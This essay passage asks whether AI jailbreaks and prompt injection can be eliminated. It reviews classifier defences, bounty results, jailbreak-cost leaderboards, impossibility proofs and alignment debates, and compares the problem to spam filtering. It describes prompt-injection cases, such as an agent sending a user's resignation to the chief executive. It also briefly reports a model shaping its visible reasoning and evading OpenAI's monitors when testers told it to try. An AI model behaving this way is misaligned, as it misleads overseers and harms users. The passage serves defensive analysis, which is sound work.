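4. Two classifiers learn from the examples. One checks each request, and the other checks the answer while the model is writing it and cuts it off if it looks harmful.

If a new danger appears, the developers can edit the list and train the classifiers again.

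Anthropic invited outsiders to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. Sharma and colleagues report in Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) that 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours over two months, and none got detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. One entry seemed to succeed, but the researchers traced it to a programming error that let a little more text through after the classifier was triggered.

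The prototype also refused too many harmless requests to be practical. A later version's refusal rate on ordinary requests was only 0.38 percentage points higher than the unguarded model's, and it needed 23.7% more computing. In an automated test with 10,000 jailbreak attempts, it cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%.

Anthropic then opened a version to the public for a week in February 2025. It held for five days. By the end, 339 people had spent about 3,700 hours on it, and four had got through all eight questions, one with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic paid the four $55,000 in total. The demonstration was easier to break than a real product, because attackers could see at once whether an answer counted and Anthropic didn't update the classifiers during the week.

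This result makes the prototype's lack of universal jailbreaks less impressive. If attackers find one universal jailbreak per 3,700 hours on average, they will go 3,000 hours without finding any about 44% of the time. The two systems weren't identical, and a rate estimated from one success is unreliable, but attackers could clearly fail for 3,000 hours against a system that can be broken.

Anthropic later offered up to $25,000 for universal jailbreaks of an updated version. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., January 2026) reported results for the old design and three successors. The paper counted a jailbreak as high-risk if, on more than five of eight questions, it got at least half as much detail as an unguarded model would give, and as complete if it did so on all eight.

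| System | Attempts | High-risk breaks | Complete breaks | Added computing, compared with the old design | Share of ordinary requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old design | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Request and answer checked together | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 28% | 0.036% |
| Two stages with a probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

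The first change used a single classifier to judge the request and the answer together, since some answers look harmless by themselves. This worked better but took more compute. The second design runs all traffic through a small classifier, which passes about a tenth of it to a better one. The first stage can raise many false alarms, because flagged traffic is only sent to the second classifier.

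The final design replaces the lightweight classifier with a *linear probe*. A language model computes many internal numbers as it writes, and the probe takes a weighted sum of them to estimate whether the exchange is harmful. This adds almost no computation because the model has already produced the numbers. When the probe flags an exchange, a separate classifier examines it and the system combines the two scores. A second filter adds little if it misses the same things as the first, but Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe and the classifier tended to make different mistakes, more so than two separate classifiers did.

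Attackers spent about 1,736 hours on the final design and found one high-risk break, which took 30 hours. This is weaker evidence of progress than the falling rates suggest. At the old design's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced 3.7 high-risk breaks on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. The questions and rewards also changed between rounds. No one in the official programme completely broke the two-stage system, but experts outside it did find universal jailbreaks, using automated tools and substantial effort.

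The drop in computing overhead is much better established. The new design needs less than 1% more computing than an unguarded model, down from about 25% more for the old one, and it refuses one ordinary request in 2,000.

### Whether a break exists, or what it costs

UK AISI has found a universal jailbreak in every system it has tested. But testing only whether one exists gives the same result for a system that takes 10 minutes to break, one that takes seven hours, and a hypothetical one that takes seven years.

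Even AES fails by that standard, since an attacker could in principle try every key, but people judge ciphers by how much work it would take to break them. Safes are also rated by the work needed to break in. Under a common American standard, a TL-30 safe has to resist an expert with tools for 30 minutes of working time.

The right measure therefore depends on what would count as a solution. If developers have to rule out every jailbreak, they have failed completely, and a fortyfold increase in the expert time needed to find one hardly matters. If they have to make jailbreaks take more time than attackers can spend, the increase is real progress, but its value depends on how much time attackers have. Suppose that time is spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from one minute to 1,000 hours of expert work. Then 79% of attackers have enough time for a 10-minute jailbreak and 45% have enough for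 a seven-hour one, so the increase stops about a third of all attackers. It would stop fewer if someone who succeeded shared the method before the developer blocked it.

FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, has measured how much it costs to jailbreak models. In *AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026), Timm, Struppek and colleagues tried 1,000 random combinations of known jailbreak methods and 500 combinations put together by experts on each of four models. They called a combination universal if it worked on more than 75% of requests in at least one dangerous subject.

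| Model | Universal among 1,000 random combinations | Universal among 500 expert combinations | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |

The zeros don't rule out successful attacks on those two models. If the 1,000 combinations were a fair sample, the success rate could still be up to about 0.3%, so as many as 300,000 of the more than 100 million combinations the toolkit can produce might work. Timm and colleagues also left out attacks that adjust to the model's responses. UK AISI's experts had broken GPT-5.6 before its release, and Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026) reported in June that someone had bypassed Fable 5's restriction on cyberattacks.

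Other measures have also improved. *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* (Hall, 2026) reports that the number of known jailbreaks that worked on Anthropic's models fell from 130 for Claude Opus 4.7 to 91 for Opus 4.8 and 11 for Fable 5, although testing of Fable 5 stopped early when Anthropic disabled the model. In OpenAI's own tests with cyber jailbreaks, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59% of requests and GPT-6 Astra, released in September, refused 91.5%, so the share that got through fell nearly fivefold.

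The most recent figures come from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which estimates the chance that a single attempt succeeds. For chemical weapons, that chance was 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra, both released in November 2026. If every attempt were independent, an attacker would have an even chance of at least one success after 12 tries on the first model and 50 on the second, and would almost certainly succeed on both within 500. A persistent attacker could therefore break either model, though GPT-6.2 Astra would take about four times as many tries.

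The best-defended models are the best evidence of whether developers can solve the problem at all, but the weakest capable model may matter more for the harm that jailbreaks do, because an attacker can choose which model to use. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) makes this point about the gap between $58 and $14,000, and adds that every weakness it found belongs to a class that other developers already defend against. In May, *Security Stress Test* (2026) found that people with little skill could get past the safeguards of the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4-Pro 98% to 100% of the time, but that kind of failure is almost no evidence about whether better safeguards are possible.

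### Could a filter stop everything?

Several theoretical arguments suggest that no filter can block every harmful answer. They need different assumptions.

The broadest impossibility argument concerns filters that judge a text by its meaning. In 1953 Henry Rice proved that no program can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has a given behaviour, unless all programs have that behaviour or none do. David Glukhov and colleagues applied this to language models in *LLM Censorship* (2023). They argued that because a model can follow instructions and write programs, a filter that always judged its outputs correctly by their meaning would have to do what Rice proved impossible.

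This argument assumes that the filter must be right about every possible output, however complicated. A developer can drop that requirement by blocking anything the filter can't understand. The filter will then refuse some harmless requests, and how many is a practical question that Rice's theorem doesn't settle. On the traffic Anthropic measured, the filter wrongly refused about one request in 2,000, although it doesn't catch everything harmful either.

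Glukhov and colleagues also pointed out that a set of harmless answers can add up to a harmful one, even though no single answer deserves to be blocked. The argument assumes that the filter judges each answer separately and that the person asking can work out the rest. A developer can partly address the first by monitoring accounts over time, but can do little about an expert who needs only ordinary facts.

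Another argument relies on cryptography. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025), which Shafi Goldwasser co-wrote, concludes that under certain assumptions, there are models for which no filter with much less computing power than the model can separate harmful requests from harmless ones. The argument uses *time-lock puzzles*, which anyone can solve with a set amount of computing but nobody can solve faster. The model may be able to decode a request hidden in such a puzzle when the filter can't.

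The result assumes that time-lock puzzles can't be solved faster than intended. One way to build them relies on learning with errors, the problem behind many quantum-resistant codes, so if that problem were easy, both this construction and those codes would fail. The result also assumes that the filter is separate from the model and weaker than it. A filter as powerful as the model escapes the argument but takes more computation. The probe in Anthropic's newest system partly escapes it with less computation, because it reuses numbers the model has computed while processing the request. Nobody has proved that a simple weighted sum of those numbers is enough for filtering.

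Yotam Wolf and colleagues made a third argument in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (2023). They proved that if training makes a bad behaviour rarer without removing it, some prompt can bring it out. Their proof treats the model as a mixture of well-behaved and badly behaved parts that respond differently enough to tell apart. It allows prompts of any length and covers only the model itself, so it doesn't rule out defences such as a limit on prompt length or a separate filter.

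These results make it unlikely that an external filter that uses little compute can be perfect, which already seemed likely from the record. They don't establish how much effort it takes to jailbreak a real system, which could take experts ten minutes or ten years to break.

### Prompt injection and the design of the system

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and OpenAI both doubt that anyone will eliminate prompt injection. The NCSC begins its argument with an older problem, SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a text box on a website and the database runs them. These attacks were common for more than a decade but are now rare because programmers learned to send commands and data to the database separately. Anyone who judged SQL injection unsolvable around 2010, when the attacks peaked, would have been wrong.

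The NCSC's David C argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that the remedy for SQL injection isn't available for prompt injection. A database treats commands and data differently, but a language model receives a single stream of text and predicts what comes next, so it has no firm boundary between its user's instructions and the contents of an email. Developers can train it to respect such a boundary most of the time. Still, David C calls these models "inherently confusable" and thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever fully prevent prompt injection.

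His argument applies to current language model designs. It would not apply to a future design that really kept instructions separate from data, so the NCSC's case is better evidence that current methods can't solve the problem than that the problem is impossible to solve.

OpenAI reached a similar view about its web browser, ChatGPT Atlas, in which the model can click, type and send messages for the user. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an automated attacker that OpenAI trained to find weaknesses before outsiders do. In one test, a user asked for an out-of-office reply, and the assistant instead sent the user's resignation to the chief executive. OpenAI trains new versions of the model against such attacks, but it compares the problem to scams aimed at people and considers it "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". Its stated aim is to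 keep making attacks harder. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra resists prompt injection significantly better than GPT-5.6 Sol, but gives no figures.

OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble the tricks con artists use on people. The comparison with scams also suggests a remedy. Businesses expect that some clerks will be fooled, so they require a second signature on large payments to limit the damage one clerk can do.

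David C recommends the same approach for AI systems. Ordinary software, which an attacker can't persuade, should limit what the model can do. One simple rule is that a model reading something from an outsider should have no more privileges than that outsider. An assistant summarising emails from strangers would then be unable to send money or open private files, so if an attacker fooled it, the user would get a bad summary.

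In 2025 Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich turned this idea into a working design. One model receives only the user's request and writes a plan. A second model reads the untrusted material but can't act. Ordinary software then carries out the plan and checks where each piece of information is allowed to go. The design completed 77% of a standard set of assistant tasks with a guarantee against the attacks it covers, compared with 84% for an unprotected system.

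Engineers got around the impossibility by no longer requiring a model that is never fooled, just as they changed the requirement for computers that have to agree on a payment. This rules out some tasks in which the user wants the assistant to act on what a stranger wrote. For those cases, David C advises that if the remaining risk is too high, people may have to do the job without a language model.

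System design helps less with jailbreaks, where the user is the attacker. The answer itself is often the harm, so taking away the model's tools doesn't prevent it. Developers can still set different limits for different users. For example, OpenAI has trained Astra to be more cautious with people it has flagged as high-risk.

### From jailbreaks to AI alignment

*Alignment* is the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend, even when those systems become more capable than people. Some see jailbreaks as a warning that this will be hard. In December 2022, less than two weeks after the release of ChatGPT, the blogger Scott Alexander argued that individual jailbreaks mattered less than what they showed in general, that the world's leading AI companies couldn't control their AIs. The companies had failed despite having money, talent and a strong motive to avoid embarrassment.

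Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, takes the most pessimistic position. In *AI: Unexplainable, Unpredictable, Uncontrollable* (2024), he argues that people probably can't control a superintelligent system and that nobody has shown they can. In an interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman that year, he said that people had made every large language model do something its developers didn't intend. He compared lasting control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine.

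Yampolskiy's comparison to perpetual motion assumes what he needs to prove. Physicists rejected perpetual motion because of a law that they had tested in many other ways, and nobody has found a comparable law about control. Yampolskiy also has an argument about time. If a system has a constant 0.1% chance of disastrous failure each year, it has only a 37% chance of lasting 1,000 years, and it will fail eventually. But this assumes the risk stays constant. If it started at 0.1% and halved every ten years, the total risk over all future time would be about 1.5%.

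Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute is just as worried but considers alignment beyond current methods rather than impossible. In *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022), he writes that people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future. He thinks the problem is deadly because people must succeed on their first attempt with a dangerously capable system. Developers can patch a jailbreak after somebody finds it, which wouldn't be possible with a superintelligence that had already taken control.

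The alignment researcher Paul Christiano replied to Eliezer Yudkowsky in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He thinks Yudkowsky's confidence comes largely from the failures of Yudkowsky's own institute, and that these are weak evidence. Christiano argued that society had spent very little effort on alignment, and that a group as small as Yudkowsky's would probably have failed at most of the problems that established fields solve routinely. He concluded that we mostly don't know how hard alignment is, and that it may well be very hard.

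The careers organisation 80,000 Hours estimated in 2022 that about 400 people worldwide were working directly on reducing the risk of an AI catastrophe. Suppose their work up to then had a 5% chance of solving alignment if a solution is possible. Someone who initially thought there was a 10% chance that alignment was unsolvable should then have raised that estimate only to 10.5% after seeing the work fail to solve it. As in any young field, continued failure becomes stronger evidence that the problem is unsolvable as the amount of work grows.

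Christiano also accepts that some failures would be impossible to recover from, but he argues that people can still learn from earlier failures of weaker systems. Much of the disagreement is about whether those lessons will still apply to a system that is more capable than the people testing it. Dealing with jailbreaks is useful practice if the lessons do apply, but otherwise even preventing every jailbreak would provide little reassurance about such a system.

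Another reply is that jailbreaks test a model's resistance to manipulation, which is separate from its aims. A jailbroken model usually does what its user wants, and fails by helping the wrong person. A misaligned model pursues something its developers didn't intend, perhaps with no attacker involved. A model that is easy to jailbreak could therefore have good aims, and one that resists every attempt might still be misaligned.

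OpenAI's tests of Astra show that these properties can change separately. The model resisted jailbreaks better than its predecessor and, in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour. But it was also better at controlling what it wrote in its visible reasoning, and it could sometimes evade OpenAI's monitors when testers told it to try, neither of which would show up in the jailbreak figures.

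If jailbreak resistance and alignment are only loosely connected, the jailbreak record should barely change beliefs about whether alignment is solvable. Suppose an observer thinks there was a 90% chance that jailbreaks would still work in 2026 if alignment is solvable, and a 99% chance if it isn't. The Bayes factor is then 1.1, which raises a 10% belief that alignment is unsolvable to about 11%.

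The connection could be closer than that, because both problems involve rare failures. In *Techniques for optimizing worst-case performance* (2018), Christiano wrote that a system can behave well on average and still fail catastrophically on unusual inputs, and he proposed searching for such inputs during training. Jailbreaks show that today's models still fail on many of them. If a model behaves terribly on one input in a million, an ordinary user is very unlikely to enter such an input, but an attacker will look for one. Even without attackers, a model that handles a billion requests a day would fail about a thousand times a day. Developers can tolerate those failures if each does limited harm. If one failure were enough for a catastrophe, as Yudkowsky fears, they would need a reliability that no language model has yet shown.

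## Spam filtering: a problem held down but not ended

For two decades, email providers' filters have let some spam through every day, but each miss does little harm and most users hardly notice. Few people expected this in 2004, when optimists thought spam would soon disappear and pessimists thought it was making email unusable.

That January Bill Gates, then chairman of Microsoft, told an audience at the World Economic Forum in Davos that "two years from now, spam will be solved", according to CBS News' *Gates*. He described three remedies. Senders might have to pass a test that only a human could pass. Their computers might have to solve a puzzle, which would take little computing time for a few messages but far too much for millions. Or recipients might set a price for mail from strangers and collect it only if the message was unwanted. Gates expected payment to prevail in the long run.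 Two days later in Cairo he shortened the forecast to 18 months, according to AFP's *Bill Gates says spam will no longer be serious problem by mid-2005* (2004).

The figures supported the pessimists. Datamation's *Gates predicts death of spam* reported that spam had just risen from 58% to 60% of email in one month, despite a new American law that critics already called a failure. In *Save the Mails*, Gillmor (2004) wrote about avoiding email programs more and more. When the two years were up, a security executive said in CRN's *Bill Gates' Spam Prediction Misses Target* that "we have a long way to go". Around 2009, Microsoft itself put spam at 97% of all email, and Cluley's *Microsoft admits Bill Gates was wrong* compared that figure with the forecast.

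A Microsoft spokesman had made a more modest prediction in 2004, that spam would fall to "a very manageable level" within a couple of years. He was predicting less damage from spam rather than its elimination, and this came much closer to what happened, though the improvement took longer.

### How the filters work

Early filters looked for words such as "Viagra", and spammers switched to spellings such as "V1agra" (MCPmag, *Understanding Bayesian Analysis*, 2003). The programmer Paul Graham spent six months writing rules of this kind. In *A Plan for Spam* (2002), he reports that looking for the word "click" caught 79.7% of spam but also 1.2% of genuine messages, and that stricter rules caught more genuine mail. He thought that for most users, losing a real message was about ten times worse than receiving spam.

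Graham then tried a statistical method, which other researchers had introduced in 1998, according to Graham (2003), in *Better Bayesian Filtering*.

1. Collect about 4,000 spam messages and 4,000 genuine ones, and count how often each word appears in each set.
2. For each word, estimate the probability that a message containing it is spam. Count genuine uses double, so that the filter blocks fewer real messages.
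3. In a new message, pick the fifteen words whose probabilities are furthest from 50%.
4. Combine them with Bayes' rule, and treat the message as spam if the result is above 90%.

Suppose a message has only two telling words. In Graham's mail, "madam" had a spam probability of 99%, or odds of 99 to 1, and "shortest" had 4.7%, or about 1 to 20. Multiplying the odds gives about 5 to 1, or 83%, so the message gets through. The method assumes that each word is independent evidence, just as the simplest formula for failed attempts assumes independent teams. Words in a sales pitch aren't independent, so the scores are too extreme, but a filter only needs to classify most messages correctly.

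Graham's filter missed fewer than 5 spam messages in 1,000 and blocked no legitimate mail, though only on one person's mail. Graham also asked how well spammers would do if they knew exactly how it worked, as adaptive attackers would. They would have to imitate each recipient's ordinary mail. In Graham's mail, the word "Lisp", the name of a programming language, worked almost like a password, and a spammer had no easy way to find that out. Many attackers of image classifiers have a copy of the network they want to fool, but spammers couldn't get a copy of every user's word counts.

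**Sender reputation.** Providers also check the sender's internet address against shared lists of addresses that have recently sent spam, and many refuse mail from listed addresses. Spammers responded by sending through botnets, which are networks of other people's infected computers. Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues (2008), in *Spamalytics*, followed about 41,000 machines in a botnet called Storm and found that 81% appeared on one such list. Of the machines that were listed only after receiving orders to send spam, half were listed within an hour and a half. Botnets would also have weakened Gates's computing puzzle, because spammers could have used other people's computers to do the work.

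**Authentication.** In 2004 anyone could put any address in the "from" line of an email, as the London Review of Books' *Short Cuts* explained. A provider therefore couldn't charge senders, or even judge them reliably, without first checking who they were. Under a standard called SPF, the owner of a domain, such as a bank, publishes a list of the internet addresses that may send its mail. The receiving server checks each message against that list, and Google slows down bulk mail that fails the check. Another standard, DKIM, adds a cryptographic signature.

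These checks make it harder to forge a bank's exact address. A spammer can still register a similar-looking domain, or send the message through a trusted company's own systems. Kaspersky (2026) describes scammers who misused OpenAI's feature for inviting colleagues to a team, so that their spam came from genuine OpenAI addresses.

In October 2023, *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox* (Kumaran, 2023) announced that anyone sending more than 5,000 messages a day to Gmail addresses would have to authenticate them, let people unsubscribe with one click and keep complaints low. Yahoo backed the same changes. The rules took effect in February 2024, with a complaint limit of 0.3%, according to HKCERT's *Google now blocks spoofed emails for better phishing protection*. Google tightened enforcement in November 2025, according to its *Email sender guidelines FAQ*.

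A spammer who tries to stay below 5,000 messages a day from each domain would need at least 200 domains to send Gmail users a million messages a day. Valimail's *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter* reports Google's count of 265 billion fewer unauthenticated messages in 2024, a fall of 65%. Some of that fall probably came from honest businesses that set up authentication for their newsletters, so the figure doesn't measure how much spam fell.

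### Spam in traffic and spam in the inbox

The share of email that is spam is a poor guide to how much spam people see. The last two columns of this table show what share of an inbox would be spam if a filter blocked 90% or 99.9% of it and let all genuine mail through.

| Date | Spam's share of all email | Company that measured it | Junk in the inbox with a 90% filter | Junk in the inbox with a 99.9% filter |
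|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2004 | 60% | Brightmail | 13% | 0.15% |
| About 2009 | 97% | Microsoft | 76% | 3% |
| 2025 | 45% | Kaspersky | 8% | 0.08% |

Even when spam was at its peak, a very good filter would have left a usable inbox. Google claimed in 2023 to block more than 99.9% of unwanted messages, and it was blocking nearly 15 billion a day. At exactly 99.9%, about 15 million a day would still have got through.

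All these figures come from companies that benefit commercially from them, security firms when the threat looks large and Google when its filter looks good. The companies also see different mail and count it differently. For December 2003, Brightmail put spam at 58% while a rival, MessageLabs, put it at nearly two-thirds. Such differences can't easily explain a fall as large as the one from 97% to 45%, but they make its exact size unreliable.

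Better filters can raise spam's share of email traffic, because spammers may send more when fewer of their messages arrive. Kanich and colleagues argued that filters had had this effect, and that years of competition between spammers and defenders had changed how spammers work without significantly changing the problem. Yet in their test accounts at Gmail, Yahoo and Hotmail, fewer than one in 10,000 of the messages they tracked reached the inbox. Many users of those services would therefore have seen very little spam in 2008, even though the amount in transit suggested that filtering had failed for years.

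### What a spammer earns

Sending spam is profitable as long as

chance of a sale per message × profit per sale > cost of sending one message

Kanich and colleagues measured how often spam leads to a sale. They ran machines that relayed commands within the Storm botnet, and changed the links in some of its spam to point to a harmless copy of the advertised pharmacy. Anyone who tried to pay got an error message. Mail servers accepted roughly a quarter of the 348 million or so pharmacy emails. The emails led to 10,522 visits to the site and 28 attempted purchases, worth $2,731.88 in total.

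That is one sale for every 12.4 million emails, or about $7.90 in sales per million. Hiring someone to send spam cost a little under $80 per million at the time, so anyone paying that price would have lost most of their money. The researchers concluded that the botnet's owners were probably running the pharmacy campaign themselves. They estimated its sales at about $3.5 million a year across the whole botnet, but they warned against applying figures from one campaign to others.

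With margins this thin, small improvements in filtering matter. Blocking 99.9% of spam instead of 99.8% makes little difference to a user, but it halves the number of messages that arrive and so roughly halves a spammer's income per million sent. Graham had hoped that good enough filters would make spammers give up. But a spammer who controls a botnet can recover some of the loss by sending more, at almost no extra cost.

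Defenders therefore looked for something that spammers couldn't replace so easily. In *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues traced nearly a billion links from three months of spam and placed more than 100 orders. One order for pills went through a website in Brazil, a payment page in Turkey and a bank in Azerbaijan, and the pills arrived from India. Spammers could buy a new domain for under a dollar and rent a new server for about $30 a month. But a new account for taking card payments took days or weeks to arrange, and few banks would knowingly accept such customers. Three banks handled payments for more than 95% of the spam-advertised goods in the study.

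Trademark owners soon used this by ordering counterfeit goods, seeing which bank took the payment, and complaining to Visa or Mastercard, which could fine the bank. *Priceless* (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, 2012) found that the sellers' accounts nearly always disappeared within 30 days of a complaint. Sellers could also lose money that the bank had held back, often more than $1 million.

The campaign hit counterfeit software hardest, because the complainants pursued every seller and each new account. After a software seller's account disappeared, the researchers' orders from that seller failed in 6 of 16 cases where there had been a complaint and in 8 of 44 where there hadn't. Those numbers are too small to prove much, but several sellers also announced that they were closing because they had lost their bank, and Savage (2013) reported that 90% of the programs selling counterfeit software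 had shut down.

Online pharmacies were a larger and more profitable business, and more of them survived. Some began to telephone new customers or ask for identity documents to keep out investigators, but these checks also put off real buyers. One person who advertised for a pharmacy complained that only about 10% of orders were going through.

The campaign didn't require anyone to recognise spam emails. The complaints in McCoy and colleagues' data concerned only 48 payment accounts, whereas a filter has to classify billions of messages written to evade it. It is hard to say how much the campaign contributed to the later fall in spam, because filters were improving too. The method also works only against spammers who sell things. A criminal who steals a password through *phishing*, which means posing as someone the victim trusts, doesn't need an account for card payments.

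### Email written by AI

AI was writing about 51% of spam by April 2025, according to Columbia Engineering's account of a study by two universities and the security company Barracuda. For emails that try to trick a company's staff into sending money, the estimate was about 14%. The researchers found that attackers mostly used AI to correct their language rather than to try new strategies. Attackers also seemed to be testing which wordings got past filters, according to Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025). One of the researchers said in TechRepublic's *AI Now Creates 51% of Spam* that text spam of this kind was not yet a reason for concern.

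Filters that rely on fixed rules and keywords get much worse when a language model has reworded the message, according to *The Phish, The Spam, and The Valid* (2025). Defenders can use language models too. The two the study tested were good at spotting phishing but struggled to separate spam from legitimate mail. Part of that difficulty will remain however good the models become, because people disagree about what is spam. A press release that most people would delete may be useful to a journalist.

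More recent reports are gloomier and mostly about fraud rather than advertising. *AI is making phishing harder to spot* (Sandle, 2026) describes a shift in November 2026 from crude mass emails to personalised impersonation. *Generative AI Is Erasing Behavioral Tells, Weakening Behavior-Only Detection, Proofpoint Reports* (The Hacker News, 2026) covers a similar warning from Proofpoint, which sells email security. *Online Scam Volumes Double to Overtake Phishing* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that another vendor, Akamai, saw detections of online scams double between July 2025 and June 2026 and overtake those of phishing. The rise could be due to more scams or to Akamai getting better at finding them.

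Keeping the damage down also costs money every year. IRONSCALES's *AI-Powered Phishing Defenses Made Security Teams Faster* (2026) reports that security teams spend 37% of their working hours on phishing, at a cost of $51,948 per analyst a year, up 13.6% since 2022. IRONSCALES sells phishing protection, so these figures may be too high. If companies stopped paying for this work, the problem would quickly get worse, whereas a mathematical theorem stays proved without further work.

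### When managing a problem is enough

Several features of advertising spam made it manageable. Targeted fraud uses the same email system but has fewer of these features, and a request to a language model for help with a biological weapon has fewer still.

| | Advertising spam | Targeted payment fraud | Help with a biological weapon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm from one success | A few seconds of attention | Sometimes a large sum of money | Possibly many deaths |
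| How soon defenders learn of a success | Often within hours | When somebody misses the money | Perhaps only after an attack |
| Who can block attempts centrally | A few large email providers | Email providers, banks and employers | The developer, unless people can download the model |
| Effect of raising the attacker's costs | Many attackers give up | Attackers choose richer targets | A determined attacker may pay |

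The harm done by each successful attempt makes the largest difference. Suppose a defence stops 99.9% of attempts and attackers make 1,000 independent attempts. On average one gets through, and the chance that at least one does is 63%. That defence is excellent against advertisements but inadequate if a single success could kill thousands of people. To bring the chance of any success below 1%, it would have to fail a hundred times less often, stopping about 99.999% of attempts.

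Spam filters improve through feedback on their mistakes. When a user marks a message as spam, the provider can use that report to protect everyone else, and the mistake has wasted only a few seconds of one person's time. Defenders can't learn this way if an attacker's first success is catastrophic or if successes stay secret. For example, someone who breaks a widely used encryption method may read other people's messages for years without anyone reporting it.

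Raising costs works best against people who want a profit. The pharmacy spammers earned less than a thousandth of a cent per message, so a small extra cost could put them out of business. An intelligence agency may spend millions to read one government's messages, and a terrorist doesn't need to make money.

Defenders can sometimes reduce the harm from each successful attack instead, as businesses do by requiring a second signature on large payments. Similarly, for biological weapons, they can control the materials and equipment, so that someone who gets good instructions from a language model still can't build the weapon.
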